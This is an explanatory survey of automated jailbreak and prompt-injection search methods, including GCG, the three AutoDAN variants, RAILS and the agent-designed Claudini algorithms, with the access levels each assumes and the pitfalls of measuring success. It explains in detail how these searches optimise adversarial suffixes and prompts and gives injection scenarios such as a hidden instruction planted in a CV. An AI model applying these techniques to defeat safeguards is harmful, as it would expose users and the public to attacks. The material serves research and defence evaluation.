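# Automated adversarial prompts against language models and agents: GCG, AutoDAN and transfer attacks, and the access each assumes

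## Language models, agents and what an attacker can have access to

An adversarial prompt is text that a person or program writes to make a language model do something its developer or user did not want. People first wrote such prompts by hand. Since 2023, researchers have published algorithms that search for them automatically, first against chatbots and later against agents, which are programs that let a language model operate software such as an email account or a file system. Some of these algorithms need a full copy of the model under attack, while others need only its replies. This difference determines who could use a method and against which systems. Many papers use the term "black-box" to mark the difference, but the term covers several different situations.

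### Tokens, refusals and the agent loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as integers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls how random it is.

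Developers also train models to follow instructions and to decline some of them, such as a request for help with building a weapon. This refusal training adjusts the same probabilities so that a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a harmful request, but other continuations remain possible. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model whose weights Meta has published. With one reply per request, they counted no harmful answers. They then sampled 100 replies to each request at an ordinary temperature, without changing the wording. Half of the requests drew at least one harmful answer according to a second language model, and about 42% did on the researchers' own informal reading. The researchers take this as a hint that training suppresses harmful answers without removing them, but they do not rule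 out that some of the extra successes are incoherent text that got past the check.

An agent runs a language model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model combines the user's task with standing instructions and a list of tools to form a prompt. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is text that names a tool and its arguments. The program carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces a final answer. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so a web page that the agent fetched at the start can still influence what it does much later.

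Everything in the prompt reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where the developer's instructions, the user's message or a tool result begins, and developers train models to give these parts different weight. But Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that nothing in the architecture keeps the parts separate, so the model processes a fetched email through the same mechanism as the user's request. The markers may also influence the model less than developers intend. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking largely from how a text sounds, even when the markers indicate a different speaker.

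A database can avoid this mix-up by accepting a query and a user's data through separate channels, so that it never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that language models may never have an equivalent safeguard, because a model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between data and instructions to enforce.

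### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt to get the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent acts on them against the user's wishes. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line of text in their CV telling the recruiter's scoring model to approve it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that jailbreaks mostly concern content that could harm the public, while injections threaten a specific user's private data, files or accounts.

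Some authors also use the term direct prompt injection, for attacks in which the user overrides instructions that an application's developer placed before the conversation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 37 papers on injection attacks, 17 on the direct form and 20 on the indirect.

A jailbreak only has to elicit text, whereas an injection against an agent usually has to cause a particular tool call with the right arguments, sometimes after several intermediate steps. Attacks on agents can also do more kinds of damage. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers, lists misused tool privileges, corrupted memory and leaked data among the failures. An injection attacker also has less access. A jailbreaker writes the whole message and reads the whole reply, while someone who plants text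 in a web page controls one fragment of the prompt and may never see the agent's answer.

### Five levels of access

Nasr and colleagues define three settings for how much the attacker can learn from the target model. These are the first three rows below. The last two rows are additions.

| Level | What the attacker has | Name in Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White-box access | The model's weights and internal states, and the ability to compute gradients | Whitebox |
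| Score access | Answers to queries, with the probabilities the model gave to output tokens | Blackbox (with logits) |
| Text-only access | Answers to queries, as replies or actions only | Blackbox (generation only) |
| Outcome-only access | For each attempt, whether it succeeded | None |
| No queries | Nothing from the target at all | None |

A gradient is a set of numbers showing how small changes to the input would raise or lower some output, so an attacker can use it to decide how to change the input. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

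Both additions have precedents in work on image classifiers. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) distinguishes attacks that need gradients, confidence scores, a substitute model, or only the classifier's final decision. *Back in Black* (2021) uses the last three as categories of black-box attack. A classifier's final decision is a single label, so seeing the output is nearly the same as learning the outcome. A language model's output can reveal much more than the outcome, because a reply can run to hundreds of words and even a refusal may show what triggered it. An attacker who plants a request for a payment and then watches a bank account learns only whether the money arrived, which is one bit of information per attempt.

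An attacker who cannot query the target while developing the prompt has to build it on another model, the surrogate, and then use it unchanged on the target. This is called a transfer attack. The attacker may well have the surrogate's weights, so a method can require white-box access to the surrogate but not to the target.

The label "black-box" does not always refer to the same level of access. Nasr and colleagues apply it to both score access and text-only access, while Hofer and colleagues use it only for an attacker who receives text. Wang and colleagues count nine of their 37 papers as white-box, including two whose attackers work from logits. Papers therefore differ on whether a method that needs output probabilities is black-box or white-box.

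### What else a study assumes

Access to the model is one of several assumptions a study makes about the attacker. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and a study's assumptions can be generous about one of these and strict about another.

Knowledge of the task matters most for agents. Hofer and colleagues treat it as an axis independent of model access. At one end, the attacker knows exactly what the user will ask and what the environment contains, down to file names and addresses. At the other, the attacker knows only the general setting, such as that the agent is an email assistant, and needs a universal attack, which is one string that works across many tasks. The attacker may also know what defence is in place, and an attack designed around that defence is called an adaptive attack.

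Access also includes control over the input. In a slightly simplified version of Hofer and colleagues' notation, the model receives C(f, a), where f is the part the attacker cannot change, a is the attacker's text, and C is the way the system combines them. For an injection, f includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool definitions, and a might be a few lines inside an email. Some jailbreak studies also let the attacker change the temperature or other sampling settings, which a visitor to a chat website generally cannot do.

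An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the number of tries, so a high score over many tries may owe little to the design of the prompt. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 1%, for which the chance is roughly 60% after 90 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison on Llama 2 13B in which the methods had different numbers of tries. A method that varies the sampling settings scored 89% using the most promising of 392 replies per request, while GCG, a 2023 method that uses gradients to choose token replacements in an adversarial string, scored 31% using a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 replies to each of 160 unmodified requests from the smaller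 Llama 2 7B, at a very high temperature, and counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about as many tries, though under a somewhat different judge.

The amount of computation an attack needs is easy to overlook because it is seldom reported beside the headline number. Nasr and colleagues calculate that the original GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to find a 20-token string. Those 256,000 evaluations are feasible on the attacker's own hardware but would be conspicuous on someone else's service.

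Evaluators often make all these assumptions in the attacker's favour. The reasoning goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a 19th-century Dutch cryptographer, who held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and attackers can work them out by trial. If an attacker fails a test for lack of information or computing time, evaluators learn little about whether the defence would stop the next attacker. Nasr and colleagues, who broke 12 published defences on this basis, assume ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They do not regard a defence as secure in any strong sense if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

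This is a sound way to find out that a defence fails. It is much weaker evidence of what a particular outside attacker could do without the model's weights, with only a few tries and a guess at the user's task, which is often what readers of attack papers want to know.

### The search loop

For all their differences, the automated methods share one loop, which Nasr and colleagues set out in four steps:

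1. Propose: produce candidate prompts.
2. Score: estimate how close each candidate comes to the goal.
3. Select: keep the most promising ones.
4. Update: revise the kept prompts, or the process that generates new ones, and repeat.

Human attackers who edit a prompt, look at the result and try again are following the same steps.

The families differ mainly in where the score comes from. Suppose the attacker wants the model to begin its reply with some text y, such as a sentence agreeing to the request. The attacker then chooses a to maximise P(y | C(f, a)), the probability of y given the full prompt. For a universal attack, the attacker maximises the sum of these probabilities over many tasks. An attacker with the weights can compute the probability exactly and can use gradients to see which replacements are worth testing, as GCG does. An attacker with score access has no gradients but can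 still obtain the probability, which the genetic AutoDAN of Liu and colleagues (2023) uses to evolve readable prompts. An attacker with text-only access does not have the probability either, and usually replaces it with a score from a judge model, a second language model that reads the reply. If the attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, a long run of failures gives the search no direction. An attacker who cannot query the target at all has to run the whole search on the surrogate.

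The proposing step varies as well, and it leaves visible traces. Methods that swap single tokens tend to end up with strings that look like noise, while methods in which a language model writes the candidates produce ordinary sentences. Perplexity puts a number on the contrast. It measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

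If the model gives every token in a text a probability of one in 20, the text's perplexity is 20, and if the probability is one in 5,000, the perplexity is 5,000. Random-looking strings have high perplexity, so a defender can screen for them without knowing anything about the particular attack. An attacker can respond by including low perplexity in the score the search gives each candidate.

### Counting successes

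Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, under a stated test of success. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that published figures often count goals instead, and credit a goal if any of several attempts reached it. Hofer and colleagues report the two separately, and they can differ widely. One of their attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 4.7% of test runs, but it succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks over four independent searches.

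The test of success matters just as much. In a hypothetical case, an attacker plants text in a web page to make an assistant email a spreadsheet to a stranger, and a researcher runs the assistant ten times. The researcher could measure success in three ways. Keyword matching counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A judge model classifies each reply by whether the assistant went along. The researcher could also ignore the replies and check the outbox for the email.

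| What happened | Runs | Keyword matching | Judge model | Outbox check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply refuses; nothing sent | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reply covers only the user's task; nothing sent | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The reply announces the email; nothing sent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The reply announces the email; file sent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The reply covers only the user's task; file sent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
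| Attack success rate | | 70% | 40% | 20% |

In practice, the gap between keyword matching and a judge model can be wider. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks that translate a request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% by a judge model. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 final replies they inspected only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help an attacker.

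Judge models are better than keyword lists, but they disagree with one another. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 replies to GCG prompts, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The measured success rates ran from 1.9% to 7.7%. One classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable and another Llama 3, while the first author's own labels showed little difference between the two. All eight evaluators agreed on most of the replies, but 39 of the 48 successes in the human labels were among the 112 replies on which they split. The human labels come from one person and may contain errors, but the disagreement among the evaluators does not depend on them.

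Success is often easier to verify for attacks on agents than for jailbreaks, because a test can check what the agent did, while deciding whether a text is harmful, and harmful enough, takes judgement. AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and messaging software, checks the state of the simulated accounts after each run. Hofer and colleagues used it to evaluate their own judge model. On runs with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the judge flagged every successful attack as successful, but only 52.3% of the attacks it flagged had worked.

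Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors affect the reported success rate. If the true rate is α, the expected measurement is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes the judge accepts and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly accepts. With a true rate of 2%, a judge that accepts every real success and one in 20 failures would report about 7%. The lower the true rate, the larger the share of the reported rate that comes from wrongly accepted failures, which makes small differences between well-defended models hard to trust.

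A success count is less reliable when the judge that produces it also guided the search. The search keeps any prompt that scores well, including prompts that do so only because they exploit a flaw in the judge. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a separate evaluator for the final count, and acknowledge that they used the same model in both roles for some of their attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

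## Search guided by gradients

Early automated attacks that used gradients had mostly failed against language models with refusal training. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented one that worked, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG appends a suffix (20 tokens in the paper's experiments) to the user's request and changes only that suffix during the search.

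### What the search aims for

Zou and colleagues give two reasons against choosing a suffix to maximise the probability of a particular harmful text. A request usually has many answers that would satisfy the attacker, and the model may be unlikely to produce the one written down in advance. A text written for one request is also useless for other requests, and they wanted a suffix that works for many requests.

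GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model open its reply with a phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. The idea comes from hand-written jailbreaks. Each token depends on those before it, so a model that has begun by agreeing will probably go on to comply. The phrase restates the request because a suffix could otherwise get a word of assent by cancelling the request and asking for a joke.

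In the notation used earlier, where y is the desired opening, a the attacker's text and C(f, a) the full prompt, GCG minimises this loss:

L(a) = −log P(y | C(f, a)) = −Σ log P(yᵢ | C(f, a), y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

A loss of 0 means the probability that the model opens with y is 100%, and a loss of 2.3 means it is about 10%.

### One step of GCG

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 640,000 ways to change a single token of a 20-token suffix. The ideal step would try them all and keep the best, but that takes 640,000 runs of the model. GCG uses the gradient to avoid most of them:

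1. Run the model once and trace the loss back to the input. This yields an estimate, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, of how much the replacement would change the loss.
2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
3. Draw 512 replacements at random from the shortlists and run the model on each to get its exact loss.
4. Adopt the replacement with the lowest exact loss, and start again.

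In the last, "greedy" step, the published algorithm adopts the best of the 512 candidates even if it is worse than the current string.

The estimate treats a change of token as if it were a small movement. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. Looking up a row has no derivative, but Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain the way round this. The lookup gives the same result as multiplying the table by a vector with a one in the token's place and zeros everywhere else, and a multiplication does have a derivative. For a replacement token v, the estimate is then

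estimated change in loss = ∇L · (e_v − e_current)

where e_v and e_current are the embeddings of the new and the current token, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the current embedding. This amounts to extending a straight line from the current point. The line is accurate nearby, but another word is rarely nearby.

In this invented example of what can go wrong, the suffix is "lamp river seven" and its loss is 2.40, which corresponds to a 9% chance of the desired opening. GCG draws the first four replacements below from its shortlist. The fifth was not on the shortlist.

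| Replacement | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| river → copper | 1.50 | 2.65 |
| seven → window | 1.70 | 2.31 |
| lamp → gentle | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| lamp → orbit | 2.20 | 2.52 |
| river → paper (not shortlisted) | 2.50 | 1.60 |

The gradient ranks "copper" first, but choosing it would reduce the chance of the opening to 7%. GCG computes the exact losses before it chooses, so it rejects "copper" and adopts "gentle", which raises the chance to 16%. It never tests "paper", which would have raised the chance to 20%, because "paper" is not on the shortlist and GCG computes exact losses only for tokens that are.

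Later papers confirm that the estimate is rough. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) calls it "by no means an accurate estimation of the resulting loss". *TAO-Attack* (2026) traces part of the error to the multiplication in the formula. The product is larger for replacement tokens in the right direction, but also for those farther away, so a distant token that is only roughly in the right direction can outrank a close one that is exactly in it. *TAO-Attack* separates direction from distance and gives priority to direction.

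A search that changes one token at a time can also get stuck at a string that no single change improves. Cardoso and colleagues used GCG to find inputs that strongly activate chosen features inside a small model. The starting string strongly affected whether a run succeeded, and prompts optimised in parallel often ended at very different losses.

Little of this was new in 2023, since AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, already used gradients to shortlist replacements and then checked them exactly. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests replacements across all positions. Zou and colleagues describe this as a seemingly minor change. It adds no model runs, because both methods test 512 candidates per step.

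### White-box results and cost

Zou and colleagues compiled AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful texts and 500 harmful instructions, which they call behaviours. An attack succeeded only if the model reproduced the target text exactly or made a reasonable attempt to carry out the behaviour. People sometimes had to judge whether an attempt was reasonable. The targets were Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and Llama-2-7B-Chat.

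| Test | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suffix per behaviour | Vicuna-7B | 95% | 99% |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45% | 56% |
| One universal suffix, held-out behaviours | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 84% |
| One prompt per exact text | Vicuna-7B | 25% | 88% |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3% | 57% |

To find the universal suffix, GCG sums the gradients and losses over 25 behaviours, adding each new behaviour only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. The held-out figures come from 100 behaviours not used in the search.

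On Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG except when the model had to produce an exact text, so searching all positions seems to help mainly on hard tasks. Oddly, on Llama-2-7B-Chat a single suffix for all requests did better than suffixes optimized for individual requests. One possible reason is that a suffix that has to work on 25 requests cannot depend on quirks of one target sentence. Another is that the universal search uses far more computation per step, since it tests each candidate on up to 25 requests.

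These are historical results for two small models from 2023. Some of the suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots from that year, even though the researchers did not have those chatbots' weights.

Testing candidates takes by far the largest share of GCG's computation. A full run of 500 steps on a single request requires 500 gradient computations and 256,000 evaluations, and a universal suffix for 25 behaviours can require 6.4 million evaluations. Even so, GCG tests fewer than one in a thousand of the possible replacements at each step.

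### Readable strings: gradient AutoDAN

*AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of gradient to build readable suffixes meant to get past perplexity filters. Liu and colleagues also released a method called AutoDAN in October 2023, but theirs uses a genetic algorithm and no gradients.

Adding a penalty for high perplexity to GCG is the simpler remedy, but it has a weakness. GCG edits a string of fixed length, and a change to an early word can ruin the sense of everything after it. Gradient AutoDAN writes from left to right instead, as a language model does, and settles each token before it moves on to the next. It ranks the candidates for the next token v by a sum of two terms:

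score(v) = w × log P(y | the prompt with v added) + log P(v | the text so far)

The first term is high if v makes the desired opening y more likely, and the second is high if v is a natural continuation. Computing the first term exactly for the whole vocabulary would be too slow, so the method first selects 512 tokens using the gradient estimate of that term, then computes exact scores only for those. Both rounds include the second term, because otherwise hardly any readable words would pass the first round. Finally, the method draws a token at random, favoring high scores, so repeated runs produce different prompts.

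The balance between the terms changes automatically with the preceding words. Many words can follow "by" about equally naturally, so the first term determines which one is chosen. After "in order", almost nothing but "to" reads naturally, so the second term has more influence.

The weight w sets how much readability the attacker gives up for a stronger attack. The table compares success on behaviours that the search had not used. For Vicuna-7B, Zhu and colleagues optimised each suffix on 25 behaviours and counted successes by keyword matching. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, they optimised each suffix on a single behaviour and used GPT-4 to judge success.

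| Model | Method | Success | Perplexity of suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 96.4% | 287,884 |
| | GCG with perplexity penalty | 86.9% | 1,143 |
| | Gradient AutoDAN, w = 100 | 88.0% | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 11.7% | 338,283 |
| | GCG with perplexity penalty | 0.0% | 16,693 |
| | Gradient AutoDAN, w = 70 | 10.4% | 197 |
| | Gradient AutoDAN, w = 100 | 11.3% | 225 |
| | Gradient AutoDAN, w = 150 | 35.0% | 769 |

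On Vicuna-7B, making the suffixes readable lowered their success rate by only about eight percentage points and gave them a lower perplexity than ordinary user prompts, whose median was 126. The reported success rates are probably too high. In a sample of Vicuna-7B's replies, 97.0% were successes by keyword matching but 85.8% by human labels. Zhu and colleagues also report a 95.5% success rate for gradient AutoDAN on Pythia-12B, another open model, but Pythia complied with 84% of the requests without any suffix.

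The trade-off between success and perplexity is clearer on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Gradient AutoDAN rarely worked there with the weight that was enough for the other models. Raising the weight from 100 to 150 roughly tripled both the success rate and the perplexity. The 35% success rate had a standard deviation of nearly 16 points between runs. Suffixes built from several behaviours did worse on this model than those built from one, whereas Zou and colleagues found the reverse with GCG. Zhu and colleagues suspect a fault in their implementation.

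Many of the finished prompts move the request into a fictional setting or demand an unusual format for the answer. Hand-written jailbreaks use both devices, though neither term of the search objective specifies them. Readable suffixes can also generalise better. Suffixes optimised for a single behaviour on Vicuna-7B succeeded on 77.6% of new behaviours, compared with 44.0% for GCG's. The attacker still needs everything GCG needs, including the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues gave both methods the same budget of 500 steps, with 512 candidates per step.

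### Later gradient methods

More than 30 later methods build on GCG. Most keep its basic step and change the ranking, the loss or the choice of positions. Another group, instead of swapping single tokens, lets each position hold a mixture of the whole vocabulary, which a gradient can adjust smoothly. Zou and colleagues had tried two earlier methods of this kind, and both failed almost completely on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

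Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) had more success with exponentiated gradient descent in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*. At all positions at once, the method multiplies each token's share of the mixture by a factor that depends on its gradient, then rescales the shares to add up to one. After each round, it takes the token with the largest share at every position and computes the loss of the resulting string.

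Biswas and colleagues tested their new method on 200 behaviours from four collections, and it beat GCG on all five open models. It succeeded on 20.5% of behaviours against GCG's 13.5% on Llama 2, and on 60.0% against 49.5% on Mistral. Its lead was only six behaviours on Falcon and five on MPT. Its advantage in speed is clearer, since GCG took far longer to run the same number of rounds. They also prove that the method converges, but the proof does not cover the variant used in the experiments, which adds Adam, a standard optimiser.

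GCG's 13.5% here is far below the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported for the same model. Biswas and colleagues used other behaviours as well as those in AdvBench, and counted a reply as harmful only if one judge model classified it as harmful and a second gave it a high score.

*Claudini* (2026) used AI coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, to design new search algorithms. The agents received a library of 33 published attack methods with their results. They wrote algorithms, tested them within a fixed computing budget and used the results to plan the next attempt, largely without human help.

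One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best new algorithm got the model to pass 80% as safe, while the best published algorithm managed 48%. The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. The new algorithms succeeded 100% of the time against it, while the best published method reached 82% even after automatic tuning. The injected text only had to make the model print a fixed word, which is much easier than causing a useful tool call. The agents had developed these algorithms on unrelated smaller models, but the search for the attack strings still used Meta-SecAlign's own weights.

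*Claudini* found no fundamentally new technique among the results. The agents mostly combined existing methods and adjusted their settings. In *Claudini*'s comparison of all the methods, automatically tuning the original GCG's settings reduced its average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, about the same as the best published successors at their default settings. Some of the improvements that papers have reported over GCG may therefore be due to comparing against a badly tuned version of it.

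### Whether the gradient helps

If the gradient's ranking is so unreliable, GCG may owe its success to the exact checks. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. However, their own gradient attack reached a 96% success rate against one defence, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) tested the idea with RAILS, a search that replaces tokens at random. Much like GCG, RAILS computes the exact loss of each candidate and keeps the best, but it has no shortlist, so it needs only score access. Both methods were run on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 20-token suffixes, about 250,000 evaluations and a single final string. The basic form of RAILS succeeded on 42% of behaviours (±4 points) and GCG on 45% (±5 points), so this comparison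 showed no measurable benefit from GCG's shortlist.

The full version of RAILS reached 80% in the same comparison. Most of the gain comes from how it chooses among the strings it has already found. The basic search submits the string with the lowest loss. The full version takes 100 strings from the whole history of the search, has the model answer each one and a judge read the answers, and keeps up to 20 that worked. Even when it could submit only one of these, it succeeded 78% of the time. GCG was not given this selection step but could use it too, so the 80% figure is not evidence about gradients. Nurlanov and colleagues also report a best result of 90.2% for RAILS against 43.9% for GCG, but they took the GCG figure from earlier papers.

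The jump from 42% to 78% shows a weakness in the loss that GCG and RAILS share. A model can begin with the desired opening and then refuse, so the string with the lowest loss does not always work. The search had often found a working string already but did not select it. Testing more strings fixes most of the problem. When Nurlanov and colleagues picked the 100 strings by lowest loss alone, about 78% of behaviours had at least one success in validation. When they took half of the 100 from different stages of the search, 86% did.

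*Claudini*'s comparison of published methods favors those that use gradients. The target was a sequence of ten random tokens, and the suffix had 15. Averaged over five models, GCG's loss was 4.43 and that of RAILS was 13.01. All four methods that *Claudini* classes as gradient-free finished in the lower half of the ranking. The compute budget does not explain why these results disagree with those of Nurlanov and colleagues. *Claudini* allowed 10^17 arithmetic operations per attack, which by its own formula is enough for somewhat over 250,000 evaluations of a text this short on a model with seven billion parameters.

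The target probably explains this. A model can already produce an agreeable opening, and many different suffixes will make one more likely, so random changes find improvements often enough. Very few suffixes lead to ten particular random tokens, so even a rough estimate of where to look avoids many wasted checks. *Claudini* warns that a method that ranks low on this test is not necessarily weak in the setting it was designed for. An experiment that varied only the target's probability would test this explanation directly.

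For jailbreaks, then, an attacker who can compute the loss seems to do nearly as well without gradients. Against agents, Hofer and colleagues found that a search in which a language model rewrites the injected text, without access to the target model's weights, significantly outperformed GCG, even though attacks on agents often aim for an exact tool call, where gradients might be expected to matter more.

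### What gradient methods presume

All the gradient methods need the weights of the model they run on. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but providers of closed models do not return gradients. Biswas and colleagues state that their method is limited to white-box settings. *Claudini* reports the same limit for the algorithms its agents discovered, and cites it as one reason why publishing them carries limited risk.

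The attacker also has to know the exact format of the prompt. The loss depends on the whole input, including the developer's instructions and the markers around the user's message, and the search fits the suffix to that text. An attacker targeting a finished product usually has to guess this format. Studies of the same model can use different prompts without this showing in their headline results. Zou and colleagues attacked Llama 2 with the default instructions that Meta first recommended, while Zhu and colleagues left the instructions empty, following Meta's revised advice, so the two papers' GCG figures for Llama 2 come from different prompts.

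The string must also work when a user submits it as text. The search chooses token IDs, but the software may split the corresponding text into different tokens. Zhu and colleagues guard against this by keeping the prompt as text and splitting it into tokens again each time it grows.

The computation required depends on the size of the target. Biswas and colleagues ran all their attacks on models of about seven billion parameters with a single workstation graphics card. For the injections against Meta-SecAlign, *Claudini* allowed 10^17 operations per attack on the 8-billion-parameter version and 10^18 on the 70-billion-parameter version. A developer testing its own model can easily supply that much computation. An outsider who has the weights of a large open model also needs hardware that can run it hundreds of thousands of times for every suffix.

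## Search guided by output probabilities

Three attack methods share the name AutoDAN, and each needs a different level of access. A success rate reported for "AutoDAN" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method was used. Gradient AutoDAN, by Zhu and colleagues, needs the target's weights. AutoDAN-Turbo, a later method, needs only the target's replies. Genetic AutoDAN, by Liu and colleagues, needs the target's output probabilities but no gradients. Liu and colleagues took the name from DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a series of hand-written jailbreaks that ChatGPT users had shared online since 2022.

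### How genetic AutoDAN works

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds new candidates from the best ones. In genetic AutoDAN, the candidates are whole prompts in ordinary English, which the attacker combines with the harmful request. The search runs as follows:

1. Start: a language model rewrites one hand-written DAN prompt many times, producing variants with the same meaning but different wording.
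2. Score: the algorithm computes each prompt's fitness, log P(y | C(f, a)), which is GCG's loss with the sign reversed.
3. Exchange words: each word receives the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, averaged again with its score from the previous round. The best-scoring words then replace near-synonyms in other prompts.
4. Select: the fittest prompts pass into the next round unchanged. The algorithm draws parents for the remaining places at random, favouring fitter prompts.
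5. Exchange sentences: some parents swap sentences with another parent at several points, and a language model rewrites some of the results.
6. Stop when the target's reply contains no stock refusal phrase, or when the rounds run out.

If S is a prompt's fitness, its chance of selection as a parent is

exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

Since S is the logarithm of the probability of the desired opening, exp(S) is that probability. A prompt that gives the opening a 6% chance is therefore three times as likely to become a parent as one that gives it a 2% chance.

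Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler version that exchanges only sentences. In the run they plot, its loss soon stopped falling, while the full version's loss kept falling.

### Why it is not a text-only attack

None of these steps uses a gradient, but the fitness score requires the probability of an opening the attacker has chosen. A model that refuses the request never produces that opening, so an interface that returns probabilities only for generated tokens does not supply that probability.

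Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) point out in *PAL* that genetic AutoDAN assumes an "echo" feature, which returns the probability of every token in a text, including those the caller wrote. Of the nine commercial interfaces they tabulated in early 2024, only Google's PaLM 2 text service and GooseAI had this feature along with probabilities. Liu and colleagues ran their search on open models rather than through a commercial interface, and call these tests white-box.

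*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless cites genetic AutoDAN as an example of a black-box attack, which it defines as one that relies only on the target's text output. A reader would conclude from this that chat access is enough to run AutoDAN.

### Results and the value of the human-written start

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, genetic AutoDAN succeeded on 60.8% of AdvBench's harmful requests and GCG on 45.4%, as scored by keyword matching. When a language model judged the replies instead, the rates were 65.6% and 43.1%. On two weaker open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, both methods scored above 97% by keyword matching, so those results barely distinguish them. All three are small models from 2023.

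The prompts were also far more readable. Those for Llama 2 had a perplexity of about 54, compared with 1,028 for GCG's. The size of the gap depends on how researchers measure perplexity, since Zhu and colleagues reported a figure hundreds of times higher for GCG on the same model.

Liu and colleagues also reused each prompt on the next 20 requests in the list, without further search. On Llama 2, genetic AutoDAN's prompts succeeded 28.1% of the time and GCG's 12.9%. On Vicuna, the figures were 81.0% and 30.6%.

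Liu and colleagues gave Llama 2 no developer instructions in this comparison. That omission matters in practice because, as they acknowledge, the genetic algorithm performs poorly on Llama 2 when such instructions are robust.

The table shows success on Llama 2, measured by keyword matching, as parts of the method were added one at a time to see which mattered.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Hand-written DAN prompt, no search | 2.3% |
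| Sentence exchange, starting from a plain instruction to answer everything | 27.3% |
| The same, starting from the DAN prompt | 41.5% |
| With rewriting by a language model | 56.2% |
| With word-level exchange | 60.8% |

The DAN prompt hardly worked alone, but starting the search from it added 14 percentage points. Using a language model to rewrite prompts, instead of simple synonym replacement, added about 15, and the word-level step that makes the full method hierarchical added fewer than five. The search that scored 27.3% in the second row also had human help, because the researchers wrote its starting prompt. An attacker who copies the algorithm therefore also needs decent hand-written jailbreaks, which developers can collect and train against.

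### Random search on one probability

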